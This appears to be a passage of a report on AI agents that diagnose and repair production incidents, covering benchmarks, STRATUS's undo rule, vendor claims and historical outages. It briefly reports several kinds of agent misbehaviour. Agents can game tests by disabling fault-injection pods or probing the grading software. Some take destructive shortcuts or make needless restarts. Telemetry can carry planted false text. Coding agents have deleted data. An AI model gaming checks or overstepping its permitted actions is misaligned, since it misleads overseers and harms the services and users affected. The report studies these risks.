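| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 63.7% | 59.0% | 17.9% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 71.6% | 60.8% | 74.4% | 28.2% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 66.7% | 57.8% | 41.0% | 15.4% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 46.1% | 27.5% | 12.8% | 10.3% |

Agents now do much better on the older problems, although the scores from 2025 and 2026 are not strictly comparable because SREGym checks recovery differently. Models newer than those tested may also do better on the new kinds of failure. Claude Code repaired 74.4% of these new failures but both diagnosed and repaired only 28.2%, so in almost half of its runs it restored the system after submitting a wrong diagnosis.

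Across all 90 problems, noise lowered the repair rate of STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 78.5% to 61.1% but hardly changed Claude Code's rate. Every agent diagnosed fewer failures correctly with noise.

### STRATUS and its no-regression rule

STRATUS divides the work among four agents. The detection agent notices the failure, the diagnosis agent looks for its cause, the mitigation agent plans and carries out a repair, and the undo agent reverses a repair that didn't work. A fixed program, not a language model, decides which agent runs next. The detection and diagnosis agents can read data from the system but can't change it.

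Chen and colleagues wanted a guarantee that a failed repair can't leave the system worse than the agent found it. They call this rule "transactional no-regression". It depends on a measure of how bad the system's state *s* is:

μ(s) = w₁A + w₂V + w₃L

Here *A* is the number of active alerts, *V* the number of broken service agreements and *L* the number of unhealthy machines, and each *w* is a positive weight. A complete outage counts as infinitely severe.

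Before a repair, the mitigation agent records the system's state. It then runs a short series of commands, called a transaction, and measures the severity again. If the severity has risen, the undo agent restores the recorded state; otherwise the changes stay. A series of transactions therefore can't leave the severity above its original level. In one of the paper's illustrations, an attempt to install a bad software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30, and the undo returns it to 15.

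The guarantee holds only under three assumptions:

- **One writer at a time.** Only one agent may change the system at any moment. STRATUS enforces this among its own agents with a lock, but the lock doesn't bind an autoscaler or an engineer who is working on the same service.
- **Faithful undo.** Reversing a repair must restore the recorded state exactly. STRATUS keeps a list of its changes with the earlier settings and reverses the latest change first. It refuses commands that it knows it can't reverse, or replaces them. Instead of deleting a file, for example, it moves the file to a backup volume.
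- **Bounded risk.** A transaction may contain only a limited number of commands, which Chen and colleagues set at 20.

Even if all three hold, the guarantee covers only the states before and after a transaction. In another of the paper's examples, an upgrade shuts down every copy of a service, patches it and starts three new copies. Severity rises from 15 to 22 and then falls to 11, so the rule accepts the repair, even though customers might have had no service in the meantime.

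Adding up different kinds of harm also allows trade-offs that an operator might reject. If all the weights are 1, a repair that clears three alerts and disables two machines counts as an improvement. Damage that becomes visible only after the second measurement is not counted.

To find out how much retrying and undoing contribute, Chen and colleagues removed them from STRATUS. These are the numbers of problems solved with GPT-4o:

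| Version of STRATUS | AIOpsLab (13 problems) | ITBench (18 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| Undo, then retry | 9 | 9 |
| Retry without undo | 3 | 9 |
| One attempt only | 2 | 2 |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless STRATUS first cleaned up after the failed attempt. Chen and colleagues explain that failed repairs often leave the system harder to fix. With one attempt, STRATUS did worse than AIOpsLab's own agent, which solved six problems, so its lead came from retrying, not from better first plans. The sample of 13 problems is small, but the gap between nine and three is large.

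The extra attempts took time and money. STRATUS averaged 812 seconds and $0.88 per AIOpsLab problem, compared with 223 seconds and $0.21 for AIOpsLab's agent. STRATUS retried at least five times in more than 30% of problems. On a live service, each failed attempt could disrupt service for customers before the undo agent reversed it.

Undo made no difference to the ITBench score because eight of the nine successes came from restarting failed pods. On those eight problems, about 44% of STRATUS's state-changing commands were errors, such as switching a program to an image that doesn't exist, which STRATUS noticed and corrected on its next attempt. Chen and colleagues warn that, without undo, a side effect that sets off no alert could stay in the system without affecting the score.

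### A repair that fails and is retried

One AIOpsLab problem shows how an incomplete undo could block a later repair. Someone has redeployed a hotel-booking application without its storage classes, the named settings that specify what kind of disk Kubernetes should supply. The databases can't get disks, so they never start, and the services that need them keep crashing.

On its first attempt, STRATUS follows a false lead about a network connection, then finds that the database for hotel locations is waiting for a storage class called geo-storage. It creates one, but chooses a type that requests disks from Amazon's cloud. The test cluster isn't set up to supply them, so the database keeps waiting. STRATUS concludes that Kubernetes has failed to recognise the new class and submits its work anyway. All 117 requests sent by the check fail.

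Kubernetes doesn't allow anyone to change a storage class's provisioner, the component that supplies its disks, after the class is created. If the wrong class had stayed in place, a later attempt to correct it under the same name would have produced an error. The undo agent therefore deletes the class, finds nothing else to reverse and hands the system back.

The mitigation agent starts again with a summary of what went wrong. This time it lists the existing storage classes and sees that the cluster supplies disks from its own machines. It creates geo-storage with a matching supplier, then does the same for the other five missing classes. The databases start receiving their disks within seconds, and STRATUS then solves the problem.

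During the second attempt, however, STRATUS also restarted Consul, the directory that the application's services use to find one another. Consul was running and correctly configured. The restart did no lasting harm in the test, but it was a premature fix, and a score based only on the system's final state does not reflect it.

### What undo cannot reach

Chen and colleagues acknowledge that they can't reverse every change, especially where an application keeps its own data or deals with the outside world. Some common actions have no true undo:

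- **Deleting data.** An operator can restore deleted records only from a copy. Restoring an old copy of a whole database also removes any orders that customers have placed since.
- **Clearing memory.** STRATUS can recreate a deleted pod from its recorded settings, but the new pod starts without the old one's memory, including anything it had cached.
- **Sending messages.** The agent can send a correction, but it can't make customers forget an email that told them their bookings were cancelled.
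- **Executing payments.** A refund is a second payment. It doesn't reverse a bank charge that the customer incurred in the meantime.
- **Exposing secrets.** An agent that opens a firewall can close it again, but anyone who copied data through the gap still has the data.

For such actions, an agent needs human approval, or at least a planned way to compensate for the damage. Designers can also restrict which actions an agent can express. *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026) describes an agent that can propose only seven kinds of repair action. Before anything runs, a separate program checks each proposal's type and scope and whether it conflicts with other work. If the program rejects a proposal, it returns the reason, and the agent may try up to three times. This prevents the agent from inventing a destructive command, but a permitted action can still be the wrong one for the fault.

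False text planted in telemetry can also mislead an agent into choosing a harmful action, so designers must treat telemetry as untrusted.

### What counts as a successful repair

The weakest test of a repair is whether the alert has cleared, and this is the main test ITBench uses. According to Clark and colleagues, a simple loop that restarts pods can pass 8 of its 18 repair problems without fixing the defect. The restarts work because the testbed applies the fault to particular pods and not to their replacements. In production, a wrong setting or a failing disk would still be there after the restart.

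An agent can also cheat by switching off the programs that inject faults. In AIOpsLab and ITBench, these programs run as pods that the agent can find, but SREGym hides them.

Checking whether users' requests succeed is better than checking alerts or pods alone. In one AIOpsLab problem, a service was running the wrong program. All its pods looked healthy, but 115 of 117 test requests failed. STRATUS checks requests as well as pods, so it kept looking, found the wrong program and replaced it. None of the next 120 requests failed.

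A service can recover and still be in poor condition. Gao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *InfraBench*, tested 18 combinations of agent and model on 12 infrastructure tasks, with three attempts at each. They checked whether the system worked, whether the repair survived events such as a restart, and whether the agent had cleaned up after itself:

| Type of check | Share passed |
|---|---|
| The system works | 91.5% |
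| The repair lasts | 80.9% |
| The agent has cleaned up | 38.9% |

Not every task had all three types of check, so the stages in the table don't all cover the same repairs. Still, every combination left some cleanup undone. Some leftovers may be harmless, such as an incident record left open, but if a fix relies on a temporary setting that is lost at the next restart, the outage can return.

None of these checks can establish whether the agent removed the root cause or only postponed the failure, as a restart would have done in the payment incident. In a testbed, researchers can tell the difference only if they inspect the component they broke or monitor the system for long enough. Operators have to rely on monitoring more often, because they don't know in advance what is broken.

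### Repairs that follow a wrong diagnosis

SREGym records both the diagnosis and the repair in each run. Repairs succeeded in 68% to 89% of runs with a correct diagnosis and in 22% to 62% of runs with a wrong one, depending on the agent and on noise. Some of this gap probably arises because simple faults are easier both to diagnose and to repair. SREGym requires a diagnosis in every run, so it can't show what would happen if agents skipped that step.

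Agents that started from a wrong diagnosis succeeded in two main ways. Sometimes they recognised a symptom and applied a familiar remedy that happened to work. At other times they saw that the failure had continued, dropped their first explanation and tried another. Without noise, STRATUS with Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts after a wrong diagnosis and 1.9 after a correct one. Each extra attempt is another chance to do harm, and the repair rate doesn't include that risk.

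On average, the agents ran 19 to 28 read-only commands before making their first change. They more often went wrong by settling on the first plausible anomaly than by acting too soon. In one problem, the front end of an online shop lacked a setting that it needed to send requests. Neither STRATUS nor Claude Code inspected the front end in any run. STRATUS attributed the fault to a low memory limit in a different service, but raising that limit didn't fix it. Requiring a second hypothesis before any change might have helped here, while requiring a certain amount of evidence wouldn't have helped much.

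Agents had similar trouble with metastable failures. Each such problem in SREGym combines a bad application setting, such as one that makes services retry too often, with a capacity limit that produces no errors of its own. No agent worked out how the two interacted, but some still ended the failure by correcting the setting and restarting the services, which cleared the excess traffic.

In an unsuccessful run, a setting was forcing programs to reclaim memory far too often. The agent noticed a delay of about 300 milliseconds between two services and decided that a network rule was adding 150 milliseconds in each direction. No such rule existed. The agent proposed repairs to the network and never restarted the services, so the failure continued.

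### Measuring the harm an agent does

Most scores count repairs and leave out any damage the agents do along the way. Gao and colleagues looked for that damage by having a language model review 16,511 commands the agents had run. It flagged 27 (about one in 600) as risky, including destructive shortcuts and attempts to probe the software that graded the test. The agents had 648 scheduled attempts, so if each flagged command came from a different attempt, about 4% of attempts included one. A flag doesn't prove that a command caused harm, and the model may have missed other risky commands.

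Tian, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *SRE-Marathon*, measure harm to users more directly. Their testbed injects about 60 faults in an hour, with roughly six active at a time on average, and watches the system for another half hour. The agent wakes every two minutes and has to work out from a stream of alerts what is wrong. To estimate how many requests fail or run slowly, the testbed calculates

D = ∫ min(1, e(t) + ℓ(t)) × q(t) dt

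where *e* is the share of requests that fail, *ℓ* the share that take more than 2.5 seconds and *q* the number of requests per second. It then divides this total by the total from a run with the same faults and no agent. Suppose the faults alone spoil 20,000 requests, and 25,000 are spoiled when the agent is at work. The result is 125%, so users would have been better off if the agent had done nothing. Unlike the no-regression rule, this measure includes harm done in the middle of a repair.

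The testbed also records what share of an agent's actions affect services outside the incident or break a safety policy. Any attempt at a forbidden operation, such as reading protected passwords, halves the agent's main score for the run.

The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100. The score gives equal weight to linking a fault to its alerts, locating it and repairing it, so an agent could score up to 66.7 without repairing anything. The agents located many faults but almost never repaired one while it was still active.

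The test is deliberately harsher than a normal hour in production. Each fault lasts 4 to 12 minutes before the testbed removes it, and the agent has under two minutes to work each time it wakes. A slower agent might have repaired more with more time, but a repair completed after the fault is gone changes a healthy system.

Limits built into the system may do more to contain damage than better tools for the agent. In a small pilot with agents that configure networks, *ANI-Gamut* (2026) found that higher-level commands made the agents more reliable and changed their running costs, but didn't change how often they damaged other customers' networks. The agents gave up on tasks they couldn't finish instead of causing such damage, and the network kept each customer's traffic separate whatever commands the agents used. The pilot had only 4 to 20 runs per condition, too few to rule out rare accidents.

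## Replayed incidents and reports from production use

Real incidents test an agent on faults that nobody chose as a test. Researchers can replay a company's old incidents, and engineers can report how an agent performed in live ones. Zhao and colleagues audited 22 published systems built on language models, looking for both kinds of evidence and for benchmark results. Fourteen of the systems only give advice, six choose their own queries but make no changes, and two can change a running system. The table counts each system once, under the strongest evidence for it.

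| What the system may do | Benchmark only | Replayed incidents | Deployment or user study | Controlled production comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 4 | 2 | 8 | 0 |
| Investigate without changing anything | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| Change a running system | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The audit found no controlled evidence that any of the 22 shortens outages or prevents more harm than it causes.

Both systems in the bottom row can act without human approval. STRATUS, which undoes its failed repairs, has results only from testbeds. Nissist follows a company's troubleshooting guides, carrying out the steps its tools support and leaving the rest to the on-call engineer. Twenty on-call engineers tried it on five incidents, but the study didn't analyse rollback. None of the 22 is at the intermediate level, where a system prepares a change and waits for approval, although AWS and Microsoft now sell agents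 that work this way.

The audit leaves out marketing claims, and a company may have run a controlled trial without publishing it. Thirteen of the 22 systems date from 2024 or earlier, so many were tested on models much weaker than today's. Newer models might diagnose more incidents correctly, but only a trial in production can show how they affect outages.

### Testing agents on old incidents

Microsoft's RCACopilot, published in 2024, is an early example of a replay. A fixed program collects the diagnostic data that engineers have specified for each type of incident, and a language model then categorizes the cause and explains it. The researchers tested it on a year of incidents. The collector also ran in production, but that does not show whether the model's diagnoses were correct. An earlier study covered more than 40,000 Microsoft incidents but gave the model only each incident's title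 and summary, with no telemetry to investigate.

In a replay, the agent benefits from other people's hindsight, because an incident file contains what the responders thought worth saving. If the engineer at the online shop had saved her comparison of memory use on the old and new versions, an agent replaying the payment incident would find the decisive evidence in the file, whereas she had to think of making the comparison. FLASH, one of the read-only systems in the audit, was tested on 250 production incidents with prepared tool outputs instead of live ones. A test like that can't show what an agent does when a query times out or the log database is part of the outage.

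The archive is also biased toward incidents that somebody detected and documented. Faults that cleared before anyone understood them have no recorded cause, so researchers can't use them to score a diagnosis.

Even the recorded cause may be wrong. In *Can Claude Fix Itself?*, a March 2026 talk about his work as a reliability engineer at Anthropic, Palcuie describes using Claude to draft postmortems. The drafts are readable and convincing, but they tend to settle on one cause when several contributed, and they leave out history that only the staff know, such as why nobody tested a backup database. His team now has Claude mark uncertain points with a "todo", and a person must resolve every one before the document becomes official. Without such a check, a company could end up testing an agent against postmortems written by the same model, and a high score would show little more than that the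 model's outputs are consistent with each other.

### What a controlled comparison requires

Zhao and colleagues found only one controlled production result, from Narya, an older Microsoft system without a language model. Narya predicts failures that would interrupt cloud customers' virtual machines and takes one of a small set of preventive actions. The evidence covers fifteen months and nine production experiments.

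Narya's narrow task made these experiments practical because software can count interrupted machines without anyone judging whether a written diagnosis was correct. Zhao and colleagues recommend starting with actions that are frequent, reversible and easy to test automatically, and they cite Narya as the example to follow. The result doesn't apply to an agent that chooses among many remedies for unfamiliar faults, since Narya never made that kind of choice.

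A team could still run a fair trial of an agent that only investigates. When an alert fires, software would page the engineer at once and decide at random whether to show her the agent's analysis. The team would then compare recovery times with and without it. The number of incidents required depends on the size of the effect. Suppose recovery times vary so widely that about two-thirds of them fall between 0.37 and 2.7 times the median, and the agent shortens all of them by the same fraction *r*. The number of incidents needed in each group is roughly

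n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / (ln(1 − r))²

The 1.96 limits the risk of mistaking chance for an effect to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the trial an 80% chance of detecting a real one.

| Reduction in recovery time | Incidents needed in total | Duration at 100 incidents a year |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | About 630 | More than six years |
| 33% | About 200 | Two years |
| 75% | About 20 | Under three months |

Small companies therefore have a good reason for not measuring modest gains. But a vendor that claims a 75% reduction should have measured it, because about 20 incidents would probably be enough to confirm it.

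Rare harm is much harder to detect than faster recovery. If an agent that can make changes causes a serious new outage in 1% of the incidents it handles, a team would have to let it handle about 300 incidents to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one such outage. A short trial could correctly show that the agent speeds up recovery but miss this more important risk.

### What engineers report

Without trials, most of what we know about agents in production comes from their users. Their accounts are selective, but they describe failures that a benchmark score would not show.

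Palcuie says that Claude doesn't fix Anthropic's incidents, and cites as evidence that his team is still hiring. He is talking about the servers that run Claude, not the deployment system on which Claude is the first responder. But he now often asks Claude before checking his own dashboards, because it can query many data sources in parallel and read thousands of log lines without tiring.

His best example is from New Year's Eve, when requests to the model Claude Opus 4.5 began to fail with internal errors. Palcuie asked Claude to investigate, using instruction files that explain how a request travels through the system and where the company keeps its data. Claude traced the errors to image-processing code that had been live for weeks. It then read some of the failing requests and noticed that each contained exactly 22 images. About 200 accounts had started sending them at roughly the same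 time. These accounts belonged to a batch of some 4,000 with the same email pattern, most of which had never sent a request. Claude concluded that this was fraud.

Palcuie says he would have looked only at the errors, treated them as a bug and not called the team that handles account abuse. The bug was real too, so the incident had at least two causes that someone could act on. Claude's extra queries mattered because they showed that the account abuse team needed to know about the incident.

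In Palcuie's main example of failure, servers lose a cache of the intermediate results that a language model stores so that it doesn't have to process all the text again for each new word. The servers then suddenly have to reprocess many prompts. On his graphs of such incidents, requests roughly double when errors appear, and then both fall together. Each time he asked Claude to explain the pattern, it answered that demand had grown and that Anthropic should add servers. He corrected it six or seven times. He says a note in Claude's instruction file prevents this particular mistake, but Claude will still confuse correlation with causation in the "other 99 situations".

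The mistake is easy to make because, as in the earlier cache example, losing a cache multiplies the servers' work even when customer traffic hasn't grown. Graphs of server load therefore can't distinguish a lost cache from a rush of customers, but the cache's hit rate or a count of the requests customers send could. Palcuie warns that a new colleague would readily accept Claude's explanation and look for more servers while the cache stayed broken. This is one engineer's experience with the models of early 2026. He gives no overall error rate and expects later models to improve.

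Despite this, Palcuie favours a quick rollback where rollback is easy. Asked what changed before an incident, Claude might find three releases and claim to have found the root cause. Palcuie treats them as three candidates, rolls back a suspect if that is simple, and checks whether the errors fall. This fits the earlier calculation, because if the three are equally likely, each has a 33% chance of being responsible, far above the 6% threshold for the reversible action in that example. He also worries that engineers who merely approve such suggestions will lose their skill.

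An agent at Amazon investigates alarms for the team that runs the servers behind Kiro, the company's coding assistant. *How We Learned to Trust an AI Agent to Triage Production Incidents* (Somarouthu, 2026) describes an alarm at 2:33 on a Sunday morning, when answers from one model were stalling midway. The agent posted a diagnosis 13 minutes and 35 seconds later.

Somarouthu writes that the agent had ruled out every competing hypothesis, yet its diagnosis still left two possibilities, a production bug or a problem with capacity scaling. The engineer had to choose between fixing the bug and escalating. The agent had saved her most of the search but hadn't verified a cause, so an escalation timer that stopped when the diagnosis appeared would have stopped too early.

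The same agent did better than Claude on another apparent capacity shortage a week earlier, when an alarm suggested that a whole model was short of capacity. The agent matched each error to the record of where its request had gone, and found that 96.5% of the errors came from just two cells, Amazon's term for separate groups of servers. A general shortage should have affected the other cells too. The agent's next explanation, uneven quotas between cells, led to the discovery of a hidden bug in a system that Kiro depends on.

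The team gives the agent read-only access to its AWS accounts, and 96.9% of the agent's tool calls only read data. The limit on access matters more than that share, which is a poor measure of risk because one destructive command can do more harm than thousands of queries. Amazon has had a public dispute over Kiro's role in a production outage, which Amazon blames on misconfigured permissions, according to TechTarget's *AWS Kiro 'user error' reflects common AI coding review gap*.

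Somarouthu's team also stores each human correction once and supplies it to every later session, so that people don't have to repeat it. This can spread mistakes just as widely. At one point, the program that captured lessons accepted whatever text was pending, so text nobody had intended as a lesson could have influenced every later investigation. Engineers now review the playbooks that the agent drafts after new kinds of incident. It is still unclear whether the stored lessons help. Zhao and colleagues found no study in which an agent's memory of one incident made a later one take fewer resources to resolve.

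*How we cut engineering triage time by 80% with AI-Powered observability*, from the recruiting software company Metaview, explains where such time savings may come from. Metaview's engineers used to spend 30 to 45 minutes on triage for each incident, nearly all of it collecting logs, traces and database records. Once they had these, they usually found the cause quickly. An agent called Devin now collects the data. If the reported 80% cut is right, triage now takes six to nine minutes. Zhao and colleagues likewise report that much of agents' advantage in production comparisons comes from gathering more evidence, not from reasoning better about the same evidence. A company whose engineers already have good dashboards should therefore expect a smaller gain.

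### From an alert to a code change

Some teams let agents continue past the diagnosis. LaunchDarkly's *Stories from the Factory Floor* (September 2026) describes three agents that take an alert to a pull request without routine human help:

- The triage agent investigates the alert. If it judges the incident real and actionable, with at least medium confidence, it writes a repair plan and opens a ticket.
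- The validator agent checks the evidence and the plan against the original alert. It can approve the plan, rewrite it or pass it to a person.
- The implementation agent writes the code change and asks the current on-call engineer to review it.

LaunchDarkly, which sells tools for controlling software releases, says the difficulty was keeping the agents from "confidently doing the wrong thing". The validator, which checks the triage agent's work, helps only if it makes different mistakes from that agent. If both mistake a lost cache for a capacity shortage, their agreement raises confidence in the diagnosis without adding information. Zhao and colleagues recommend giving such a validator its own evidence or a fixed, non-AI test.

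This arrangement suits lasting repairs better than emergencies. In the shop's payment incident, customers would have had to wait for someone to review, test and release the cache limit, and a rollback was quicker.

Krafton, the publisher of the game *PUBG: Battlegrounds*, uses AI agents only as assistants. They search across data sources, draft postmortems and runbooks, and write the weekly handover. TechTarget's *Datadog shops* reports that Junghun Kim, a Krafton engineer, explained this limit at a conference in June 2026. He said that AI can still misjudge an incident, and that the risk to the service is too high if it then takes a critical action that is hard to reverse.

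Krafton's results are nevertheless as good as many that vendors advertise. Its average time to detect an incident fell from 8.8 minutes to 1.6, and its average repair time fell 81%, from 53.5 minutes to 10.3. It had 107 incidents in 2024 and 24 in 2026 up to early June, about half the earlier rate. Kim credits the company's response platform, including clear ownership of code, agreed severity levels and guardrails, and "not some sort of AI magic". If Krafton had bought an agent halfway through, anyone simply comparing the figures before and after would have attributed improvements to the agent that came from reorganising the work.

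### Who measured the vendors' figures

When AWS launched its DevOps Agent commercially, it said that customers and partners in the preview had reported "up to 75%" shorter recovery times and 94% root-cause accuracy. In the announcement, AWS doesn't say how many incidents these figures cover, how the incidents were chosen or who decided that a diagnosis was correct. "Up to" describes the best result, so a typical customer may have seen a much smaller improvement. The table combines the announcement with a separate AWS page of customer stories, which gives more detail.

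| Customer | Reported result | Incidents | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western Governors University | Resolution in 28 minutes, 77% faster | One | An estimated two hours |
| Zenchef | Investigation in 20–30 minutes, about 75% faster | One | An estimated one to two hours |
| Applied Data Finance | Average recovery down from 9.07 to 3.25 hours | Infrastructure incidents, number not given | The period before adoption |
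| Amazon Ads | Investigation time down 58%, recovery time down 33% | Tickets from nine teams, April–May 2026 | Not described |
| Audible | 84% accuracy, median resolution of 8.5 minutes | Number not given | Human-only efforts |

Two of these organisations, Amazon Ads and Audible, belong to Amazon. Other entries on the page aren't production results. Commonwealth Bank of Australia recreated a fault to test the agent, Deloitte broke a trial application on purpose, and RMIT University predicts how much time it will save.

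Estimates of the time saved deserve particular caution. Nobody can rerun an incident without the agent, so someone who already knows the answer and how the agent reached it has to guess how long people would have taken. For Zenchef, which makes restaurant software, the saving could be anywhere from 50% (30 minutes with the agent instead of an hour without it) to 83% (20 minutes instead of two hours).

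Selective reporting can make an agent look impressive even when every published number is accurate. Companies whose trials went badly rarely appear on a vendor's website, and a customer with a hundred investigations will probably describe a memorable success. Before-and-after comparisons can also overstate an agent's effect, because a company is more likely to buy one after a run of long outages, and an unusually bad period tends to be followed by a more ordinary one with or without an agent.

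Accuracy figures also depend on what counts as correct. As the OpenRCA 2.0 results showed, naming one faulty service is much easier than naming exactly the right set of causes, and AWS doesn't say which of these its 94% measures. The number of incidents matters too. If the 94% came from 47 correct diagnoses out of 50, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%.

Accuracy figures can also leave out cases where the agent gave no answer. At Amazon Ads, 86% of tickets received an automated root-cause analysis. If an agent with that coverage were right in 94% of the analyses it delivered, it would have correctly diagnosed about 81% of all tickets. The 94% comes from a different group of customers, but the example shows why buyers should ask for both coverage and accuracy.

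The newest claims are no easier to check. In a December 2026 interview that Stevens reports, NeuBird's president said that one large technology company used to take a week to roll out a security patch, and that NeuBird's agent can identify, build and release one in "milliseconds to seconds". That might be how long the agent takes to make its own decisions, but it can't include a careful trial on part of the service. The shop's faulty release took most of an hour to cause visible trouble, so a check lasting only seconds would have passed it.

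### Why faster diagnosis may not shorten outages

Amazon Ads' results are the most informative in the table because they separate investigation from recovery. Recovery also includes detecting the fault, choosing a fix, getting approval, carrying it out and checking that it worked. If an agent shortens only the investigation, then

reduction in recovery time = share of recovery spent investigating × reduction in investigation time

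The Amazon Ads figures give 0.33 = share × 0.58, so investigation would have taken about 57% of recovery time before the agent was introduced. An agent that diagnosed every fault instantly could then have cut recovery time by at most 57%. To reach the 75% reduction in AWS's announcement, it would also have to speed up the other steps. Faster diagnosis would not, for example, have removed the procedural delays in the Microsoft Teams incidents described earlier.

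The median outage length can also fall much more than the average. Suppose a team has ten outages a year, nine of 20 minutes and one of ten hours. An agent cuts each of the short ones to five minutes but can't help with the long one. The median falls by 75%, but total downtime, and therefore the average, falls by only 17%, from 780 minutes to 645 in total. Audible's 8.5-minute median could go with either a large or a small reduction in its total downtime.

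Responding to incidents faster does not make them rarer unless the team uses the time it saves to remove their causes. Amazon Ads reports that its incident volume stayed stable, which it takes as a sign of pure efficiency. An agent that relies on restarts could even improve average recovery time without reducing total downtime. If it turns one 60-minute outage into six 10-minute outages with the same cause, the average falls by 83%, but customers still lose an hour of service.

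## Outages in which an automated or hasty fix did damage

Outsiders know about fixes that made an outage far worse mostly from accounts of individual failures, which regulators, companies and victims sometimes publish in detail. At Knight Capital, GitHub and AWS, people or conventional programs were trying to keep a live system working, and their repairs did damage. The cases with AI agents fit the subject less well. In the deletions at Replit and PocketOS, the agent was doing ordinary coding work. The published accounts of two disputed cases at Amazon do not establish whether anyone was responding to an incident in either one.

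### Knight Capital removes the code that worked

Knight Capital, a US stockbroker, lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of faulty trading on 1 August 2012. *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings, traces the loss to one server. Knight's order router, which split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges, ran on eight servers. In the days before, a technician had copied new code to seven of them and missed the eighth, which still held Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new code reused the setting that had once switched Power Peg on. A counter had once stopped Power Peg when an order was complete, but Knight moved the counter in 2005 and didn't retest the function.

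When the market opened, orders with that setting reached all eight servers. Seven handled them correctly, but the eighth kept sending orders to the market long after it had filled the customers' requests. Knight made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders.

Nobody at Knight had realised that the servers differed. The technology team looked for the fault while the router kept trading, and in one attempted fix they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it. The order doesn't record the team's reasoning, but the new code was an obvious thing to suspect, since customers had begun using it that morning. With the new code gone, the same setting started Power Peg on those servers too.

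Undoing the latest change usually risks little, as in the earlier example with the 6% threshold, but Knight's rollback risked much more. Suppose each server handled an equal share of the orders. A correct rollback would have stopped the bad trades from one server, while a mistaken one could start them on seven more. Over the same period, *L* was therefore up to seven times *B*. That puts the threshold L / (B + L) as high as 7/8, so the team needed to be up to 87.5% sure that the rollback was correct.

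A quick count of the orders leaving each server could have shown that the new code wasn't at fault, because the servers that had it weren't misbehaving. Between about 8:01 and the market's opening at 9:30, Knight's systems also sent staff 97 emails that named the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these emails as alerts, and nobody used them to diagnose the problem, before or after the opening.

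The best early action would have been to disconnect the router from the market, which would have stopped the bad trades without any diagnosis. Knight had no procedure for this, and the SEC criticises the firm for not giving its technology staff clear guidance on when to do it. Senior staff saw positions building up in a holding account as soon as trading began. The account had a $2 million limit, but no software enforced it and the monitoring screen didn't display it. Knight ended up with unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion.

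A rule to disconnect after five minutes without a verified cause would probably have saved Knight a great deal of money, since the loss averaged about $10 million per minute of faulty trading. A second technician checking the installation could have prevented the incident. The order does not give the time of the rollback, so the amount the rollback added to the loss is unknown. The order also contains no account of how Knight finally stopped the trades.

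### Failover at GitHub and AWS

Companies have for many years automated failover, which means switching work from a failed system to a standby. At GitHub, which hosts software projects, failover turned a 43-second network break into more than 24 hours of degraded service. According to GitHub's *October 21 post-incident analysis* (2018), maintenance work on optical equipment cut off the company's main data centre on the US East Coast at 22:52 UTC. GitHub manages its databases with a program called Orchestrator, which selects the copy of each database that accepts changes. Orchestrator's instances on the West Coast and in a public cloud still formed a majority, so they switched changes to the West Coast copies.

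By then, the East Coast databases had accepted a few seconds of changes that never reached the West. When the link returned, GitHub's applications started writing to the West. Each coast now held changes that the other lacked, so GitHub could not safely switch back. Applications in the East also had to send every change across the country, and many couldn't function with the delay.

The first alerts came at 22:54, after the data on the two coasts had diverged, so no engineer could have diagnosed the fault in time to prevent this.

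The engineers' own response was close to a diagnostics-first procedure. Within 15 minutes they had queried Orchestrator, found that its map contained only West Coast servers, and locked the deployment tools so that nobody could introduce another change. At 23:09 they changed the site's public status, which automatically alerted an incident coordinator, and soon afterwards they paged more database engineers. They then chose a slow recovery to keep the more than 30 minutes of users' work that the West Coast servers had accepted. They rebuilt the East Coast databases from backups and waited for the copies to catch up. Service returned to normal 24 hours and 11 minutes after the break. GitHub reports that it lost no user data, though it still had to reconcile the stranded changes, including 954 in one of its busiest groups of databases.

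Even careful mitigation had side effects. To protect data, GitHub paused webhooks, the automatic messages it sends to other services, and stopped building customers' web pages. The company used the same page builder for its own announcements, so the pause delayed its explanation to users. When engineers restarted the queue of more than five million webhook events, the system dropped about 200,000 that had passed their expiry time. They noticed, paused the queue again and extended the expiry time.

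If Orchestrator had waited one minute before acting, the link would have come back first. The same wait would add a minute to the outage whenever a data centre had really failed. Counting only minutes, the wait would save as much time as it added if one failover in about 1,450 went as badly as this one. But a minute without a working database does more harm than a minute of degraded service, so bad failovers would have to be more common than that to justify waiting. GitHub instead planned to stop Orchestrator from moving this role to another region. The program had "behaved as configured", but its configuration allowed an arrangement that GitHub's applications couldn't support.

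Several automated repairs went wrong in the AWS outage of 19 and 20 October 2025. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption*, the outage began in the programs that maintain the network addresses of DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. One program writes plans that list the addresses, and three others apply them independently, so that the work continues if one fails. One of the three had fallen far behind. It had checked at the start that its plan was newer than the one in use, but this was no longer true when it applied the plan, and it overwrote a much newer one. Another of the three was deleting old plans at the time and deleted the one that had just come into use, which removed every address for DynamoDB's main entry point in the affected region. Engineers had to repair the damage because the programs couldn't.

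An agent could make the same mistake if it checked the preconditions for a restart when proposing it but not again after an engineer approved it.

AWS's engineers identified the fault within 50 minutes and had restored the addresses by 2:25 a.m., but the failure had spread to EC2, the service that rents out virtual servers. A management system had lost its links to many physical machines and tried to renew them all. The attempts took so long that they expired, which added more attempts to the queue. AWS calls this "congestive collapse", which closely resembles the metastable failures described earlier. The engineers had no recovery procedure for it and tried several mitigations before limiting incoming work at 4:14 and restarting selected machines. This cleared the queues, and the links were back by 5:28. The restarts helped here, but the engineers had reduced the load and didn't restart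 everything at once.

The next repair, an automatic failover, took working capacity away from AWS customers. AWS's load balancers, which distribute requests among servers, have a health-check system that removes any server that seems to have failed. New servers were now entering service before their network settings had arrived, so healthy machines alternately failed and passed the check. The constant changes overloaded the health-check system, and the resulting delays triggered the failover, which left some customers' applications without enough servers to carry the load.

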